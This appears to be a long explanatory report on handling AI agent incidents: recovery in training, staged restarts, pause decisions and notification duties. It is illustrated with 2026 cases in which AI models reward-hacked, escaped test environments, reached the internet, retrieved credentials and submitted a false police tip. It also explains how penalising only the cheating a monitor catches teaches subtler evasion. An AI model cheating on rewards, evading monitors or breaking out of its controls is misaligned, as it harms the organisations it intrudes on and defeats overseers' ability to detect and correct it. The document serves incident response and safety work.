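A model still in training poses an extra problem because it may have learned from the incident. In reinforcement learning, the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library but found a way to copy the original. The copy scored well, so training reinforced the cheating.

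Key Practice 7 calls for "training-safe recovery", meaning the repair must neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. The obvious remedy of penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it can make the behaviour harder to detect. Suppose the model cheats in 100 runs, and a monitor flags 90 crude attempts and misses 10 subtle ones. If the developer penalises the 90 and still rewards the 10, the model learns to cheat subtly, so alerts fall and the repair appears to have worked.

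Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of a safer repair. In February the company saw a model in training write notes to a "reviewer" that its tasks never mentioned, and add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits. It also had to change the training tasks, because the old ones could have taught the model the same habits again. When Anthropic later added a monitor to high-risk training, it modified the monitor to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

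Anthropic also tested how much harm rewarded cheating can do by training a model on 80 real training tasks in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree. Although the attacks were simulated and the training was unusually bad, the results give developers a good reason to check what a model learned before an incident, as well as what it did during it.

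Other models can inherit this behavior, so OpenAI stopped training and running the models derived from the one that drove the July intrusion. The wholesaler has to recheck its cheddar forecast for much the same reason.

### A staged restart

The wholesaler can bring its invoice agent back in three stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
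| Read-only | Read live invoices and draft payments, which clerks compare with their own | 300 varied drafts with no serious error; the stop works in two unannounced tests | Any serious error: repair the cause and start the count again |
| Limited writes under review | Make up to 20 payments a day of at most $500, with a clerk approving each one | 200 payments with no serious error; clerks catch at least nine of ten planted errors | Any serious error, or two missed plants: return to read-only |
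| Normal limits | Pay up to $5,000, at most one payment a minute | None; clerks keep checking a random tenth | A duplicate payment or an attempt to change bank details: pause, then return to read-only |

A serious error here means paying twice, paying the wrong amount or paying the wrong account. During the read-only stage, the company should withhold the bank key from the agent rather than just tell it not to pay. The drafts should go where no other agent reads them. The planted errors test whether the clerks approve bad payments out of habit.

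When an agent that handles invoices restarts after a week's stop, hundreds of overdue invoices may be waiting, so someone should check the queue and release it at the normal rate. If three agents restart on the same morning, a new error could come from any of them, so restarting them a few days apart makes the cause easier to find.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If the agent drafts 300 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. An agent with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. Since this is just under 5 per cent, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent, but it can't rule out much smaller rates. In general, *n* clean trials allow a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* at the same confidence level, so showing that the rate is below 0.1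 per cent takes about 3,000 clean trials.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real work. If the 300 drafts come from ten invoices copied 30 times each, and the agent always treats copies the same way, the company has only ten useful trials, which are compatible with an error rate of up to 26 per cent. It is also a mistake to repeat the whole test until the agent passes. An agent with a true error rate of 1 per cent has about an even chance of producing 300 clean drafts at least once in 14 attempts, even if the team changes nothing between them.

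The number of trials needed depends on what an error costs. The agent handles 60 invoices a day, and keeping it off costs $400 a day in lost discounts. If each error cost the full $5,000, resuming normal service would be worthwhile only if the error rate were below about 0.13 per cent (400 / (60 × 5,000)). Showing that the rate is that low would take about 2,250 trials without an error, or more than seven weeks of read-only work. If suppliers returned most of the money and the average loss were $500, the threshold would rise to 1.3 per cent, and 300 trials would be enough. Arranging easy refunds with suppliers could therefore save the wholesaler weeks of testing.

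### Early restart or long shutdown

AI developers faced a larger version of this choice in 2026, with much less certainty about the cost of a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic both published conditions for resuming work:

| Work that stopped | Conditions for resuming |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, July | A more limited route for running code, then a separate decision on each workload |
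| OpenAI: largest planned training run, still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs, tests of safeguards and more evidence that models behave as intended |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations, resumed by 31 August | Evaluators' commitment to isolate and monitor the model, look for escape routes and state its limits |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training tasks, mostly resumed by 31 August | A new monitor; some tasks also need manual review or an updated monitor |
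| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models, September | No internet access, repairs after attack tests, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |

Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, judged Anthropic's approach narrower than OpenAI's. The narrower approach may be reasonable, because Anthropic's July incidents involved an outside test environment that somebody had mistakenly left open to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through controls on its own systems. But Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and it has added tests for it, including a security puzzle with no permitted solution. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, which kept those tasks in use for longer, so the value of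 a condition such as "manual review" depends on the quality of the reviewers.

Long shutdowns are expensive. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. Experts put the computing cost of the July investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A complete shutdown can also delay safety work, since researchers need running models to study how they behave. OpenAI therefore moved safety and alignment workloads to its new, more secure environments first.

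Later events suggest that the August conditions were too weak, or that OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused again. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents attacked the new defences, escaping from test environments, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also lists communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Some of these weaknesses probably existed while models were training in early September.

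OpenAI spent the 11 days looking for new routes onto the internet as well as repairing the known one, which made them more useful than their number suggests. But according to its statement in The Tribune, the tests revealed no easy route that its monitors would have missed. This narrow assurance doesn't rule out a difficult route that the monitors would miss, or an easy one they would notice.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

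The best compromise is probably to resume small runs early, under the new controls, and keep the largest paused until outsiders have tested the repairs. OpenAI resumed small runs this way in August, but it did not specify in its post how much "more evidence of alignment" its largest run needed, so outsiders could not judge whether it had met its own condition. Publishing the tests and pass marks at the start of a pause would make it harder for a company to lower its standard as the delay becomes more expensive.

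## Notifying affected parties, authorities and the public

An operator can repair its own systems and restart its agent while an organisation that the agent broke into still doesn't know about the break-in. That organisation may have a stolen password in use or a strange file on a server, and can't deal with either until somebody tells it. The Key Practices list reporting as the last of five stages, but The National Law Review describes it as work that continues throughout the response.

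### Who needs to hear what

| Audience | What they need first | When | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent entered or passed through | Times, accounts and addresses, and what to block | Within hours, by telephone | The cause, transcripts and lessons |
| Model provider, harness vendor and any testing supplier | The model version, the run, and a request to keep records | The same day | Whether their product was at fault |
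| Regulators | The facts that the law asks for | By the legal deadline | The final report |
| Police | Any danger to people, suspected crime, or false information the agent sent them | At once if someone is in danger, otherwise within a day or so | The full evidence |
| The public | What happened, who may be affected and what they should do | Once publication would not expose an open weakness | The technical report |

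Under Key Practice 8, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems were not its final target. In July that would have included the Modal customer whose web application the agents used as a relay. Operators should also give timelines and transcripts to the affected organisations' responders, and share lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.

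Under Key Practice 9, an operator first meets its legal duties, including any reports to CISA and law enforcement. It can then voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The agencies want these voluntary reports to explain what the agent did without permission, why it did so, and which systems it compromised. Under Key Practice 10, the operator should tell the public "where appropriate, as early as feasible", as The Vanguard USA puts it, which leaves the operator a lot of discretion.

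An early warning may contain little more than times, accounts and addresses. The recipient can use those to search its logs, block a connection and stop the deletion of old records. It can take weeks to prepare a full explanation of how and why the agent got in, everything it touched and what the operator has changed. If the operator waits to send both together, the recipient goes without facts it could have used on the first day.

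NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, includes the objection that short deadlines may leave no time for thorough analysis. That is a good reason not to demand a full explanation within a day, but an early warning needs hardly any analysis. Filing a report with a regulator also doesn't revoke a stolen key, and the slides caution against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

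### Three delays in 2026

The three delays cited earlier as reasons to keep records longer ended with different events. OpenAI's 84 days ended when it told the victim, Anthropic's 72 days ended when it noticed the false tip, and Google's four months ended when it publicly confirmed the breaches.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | Gemini breaches (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
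| Incident | 19 June | 18 July | May |
| Developer finds out | By 12 August | 28 September | Late July |
| **Time to discover** | **About 54 days** | **72 days** | **Two to three months** |
| Developer tells those affected | 10 September | 7 October | No published date |
| **Time to tell** | **About 29 days** | **9 days** | **Unknown** |
| Public learns | Late September | 9 October | 18 September |

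*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. At around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI emailed the agency at 02:42 on 10 September, just under 83 days later. The usual figure of 84 days seems to count from the American date of the intrusion, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email.

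OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. The company said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI still made a serious mistake in its email to Services Australia, writing that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September, it said that the model had retrieved credentials, in a statement reproduced at length in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. Unless OpenAI had corrected the email privately, Services Australia had 18 days in which it might have seen no need to replace the credentials.

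OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Nobody read it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the agency's team spent the following days checking that the vulnerability was real. The agency confirmed it on 15 September and told the national cyber agency the same day, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports. The prime minister's office learned of it about four days later. Services Australia's process was slow too, but a subject line such as "Our AI agent entered your server" might have sped it up.

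In the Philadelphia case, nearly all the delay came before the false tip was discovered. Anthropic had a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and perform tasks on random web pages. On a police website about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form claiming that it might have information about a case. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. After Anthropic told police about the tip, they found it in their records and confirmed that it had gone to spam and never reached investigators, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

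A false tip does the most harm in the first days, when a detective might follow it up. Anthropic could have found this one sooner by keeping a list of every form its agents submitted and having someone check those sent to police and government sites each day. It then took nine days to tell the police, a delay that was shorter than the time it took to find the tip but harder to justify. Anthropic stopped the test responsible on 28 September, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*. It could have told the police that day that the tip was false and asked them to ignore it.

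While the security company Irregular was testing Google's Gemini, the model entered the systems of three real companies because the test environment had internet access by mistake. Google learned of the breaches from Irregular and confirmed them publicly only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google said it had notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew. Google gave no date, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies heard within days or months.

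Tests by the same supplier, Irregular, had led to breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular told the developers in late July, but the four companies disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Readers could easily have mistaken one badly configured test environment for four unrelated failures. A joint notice from Irregular and its customers would have explained the common cause on the first day.

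Anthropic's handling of its own Irregular breaches shows that a developer can notify victims quickly. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on Thursday 23 July, identified the three incidents on Friday and notified the affected organisations on Monday. If OpenAI had moved that fast after 12 August, it would have notified Services Australia in mid-August.

### Why 90 days of logs may be too short

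TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period for audit logs. On that schedule, Services Australia would have deleted its entries for 19 June on 17 September, seven days after OpenAI's email and two days after the agency confirmed the vulnerability. The agency may well keep its logs for longer, but many companies would have faced that deadline. For a Gemini breach on the last day of May, the entries would have been deleted on 29 August, almost three weeks before Google's public confirmation.

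Systems usually delete the oldest log entries first, and those are often the most useful. Suppose an agent enters a company's server on 1 March, returns on 20 March and 10 April, and the company hears about it on 5 June. If the company keeps logs for 90 days, it can examine the second and third visits but not the first. To find out how the agent got in, or whether the agent created an account that day, it has to rely on transcripts from the agent's operator, who has an interest in making the incident look small.

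The recipient of a notice should therefore suspend log deletion before doing anything else. Keeping logs for six months, as suggested earlier for agents' trajectories, would also have been enough for the victims in all three cases. For a company that writes 5 gigabytes of audit logs a day, extending retention from 90 to 180 days means storing another 450 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, that costs $9 a month, although searchable storage costs more.

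### Legal duties in December 2026

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | **Not yet, in practice:** 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
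| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, to the national cyber authority | An incident that could severely disrupt their services, cost them severe losses or do considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours; notification in 72 hours; final report a month later | 18 October 2024, through national laws, some of them late |
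| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models (trained with more than 10²⁶ operations), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases where a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a state office | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | **Not yet:** 1 January 2027 |
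| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Critical-infrastructure organisations that CISA's rule names, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | **Only when CISA's final rule takes effect** |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K | US-listed domestic companies, in a public filing | A cyber incident on their systems that they judge material | Four business days after that judgement | December 2023 |

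The Article 73 dates follow from the postponed high-risk rules, since the article applies only once systems count as high-risk. The CIRCIA row needs the most care. CISA missed its original date for the final rule, so a company should check the rule's current status before relying on it. Congress may add to the list. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

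Most AI-specific notification duties apply only when harm is severe. The Medicare intrusion and the Philadelphia tip injured nobody, so they probably fell outside SB 53 even though it was in force. Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* says that a delay like the one in the Philadelphia case might not breach Europe's AI Act either.

Suppose a German machine maker with 400 employees runs a purchasing agent on a rented model. On 3 December the agent can't open a price list. It finds an old access key in a shared document and uses it to enter a US supplier's server, where it opens 2,000 files.

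NIS2 is the only law in the table likely to matter to the machine maker, because machinery manufacturing is one of its listed sectors. Whether the maker must report depends on how much damage the supplier could suffer, which the maker can't judge from outside. It should probably send the 24-hour early warning anyway, since under Article 23 notifying does not by itself increase the sender's liability. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not cover a purchasing agent even if they already applied.

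The model's provider probably has nothing to report under the AI Act or the two state laws, because nobody has suffered the kinds of harm they list. If the supplier is a US-listed company, it must decide whether the incident is material, and if it runs critical infrastructure, CIRCIA may apply. Privacy laws may also apply if the files contain personal data.

No law in the table clearly requires the machine maker to tell the supplier, because the laws mostly require reports to authorities. A contract might require it, but the machine maker should tell the supplier either way, since the supplier can't replace the key or work out its own legal duties until it knows about the intrusion.

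### The first notice in five items

The machine maker could send this on the same afternoon, under the subject line "Our AI agent entered your price server today":

1. **What happened:** Our purchasing agent entered your price server without permission on 3 December, between 14:10 and 14:32 UTC.
2. **How to find it:** It used the account "prices-archive" and connected from the internet address at the end of this message.
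3. **What we know:** It opened about 2,000 price files. We have not yet checked whether it copied credentials or changed anything.
4. **What to do now:** Please disable that account and stop deleting logs. We stopped our agent at 15:05 and are keeping its records for you.
5. **Whom to call:** Our head of security answers the number below at any hour. To confirm that this message is genuine, call our main switchboard. We will write again by 15:00 UTC tomorrow, even if we have nothing new.

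The wording of the third item matters because "we found no evidence" sounds reassuring even when nobody has looked properly. If a later check finds that the agent copied credentials, the machine maker should call immediately and put the correction at the top of its next message.

A stranger who writes that their AI has broken into a server sounds like a fraudster, so the machine maker should telephone first and offer a way to verify the call. If nobody at the supplier acknowledges the message within, say, four hours, the maker should try another contact and then ask the national cyber agency to pass the warning on. Even a careful sender may struggle to find the right person. Anthropic mentions reaching only two of its three affected organisations. TechRadar advises potential victims to make themselves easy for AI developers to find, and publishing a security contact that someone checks at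 weekends would help.

### When to disclose and who should approve it

Operators have reason to hesitate before sending an early notice, because it may be wrong and people ignore companies that send many mistaken warnings. But waiting does not guarantee accuracy, since OpenAI's email was wrong even after four weeks of checking. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

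Security concerns justify delaying a public announcement more than they justify delaying a private notice. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models but left out the Medicare intrusion. Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before, so a public report could have drawn attackers to it. Government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The operator and the victim should agree on a publication date, perhaps no more than 30 days after the victim fixes the vulnerability, so that neither can postpone it indefinitely.

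The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google gave a different reason for its silence, that Gemini had done no damage to the three companies. That could justify withholding the companies' names, but it is a weaker reason for saying nothing at all. If Google had disclosed the incident, other organisations that run similar tests could have checked whether theirs were also connected to the internet.

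Legal exposure is the hardest to weigh. Unauthorised access can be a crime, and Australia's government asked its taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. A lawyer may want to review every word of a notice. But delay can draw public criticism, as it did from both the Australian prime minister and the Philadelphia police, who objected to how long they had waited to be notified. The first notice can include the times and addresses but leave out opinions about fault and cause, which carry most of the legal risk. Lawyers can direct the investigation that follows to keep their advice confidential where the law allows.

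The incident commander should approve the early warning, since a victim may need it at night. A lawyer should have an hour to correct it but no power to hold it back. The heads of legal and security can jointly approve reports to regulators, and a senior executive should approve public statements after an investigator has checked the facts. If the commander's team ran the agent, someone from another team should release the warning.

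Whoever approves a message should check each factual claim against the original records, particularly if software helped to write it. OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI for some of the wording and formatting of the Medicare email, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. People checked the final version before sending it but did not catch the claim about credentials.

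Executives also need to know which notices have not been sent. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in person. The intrusion did not come up, although the company's security team had documented it almost three weeks earlier. If staff had kept a list of unsent notices and checked it before any meeting with an affected organisation, Altman would have had the chance to raise it.
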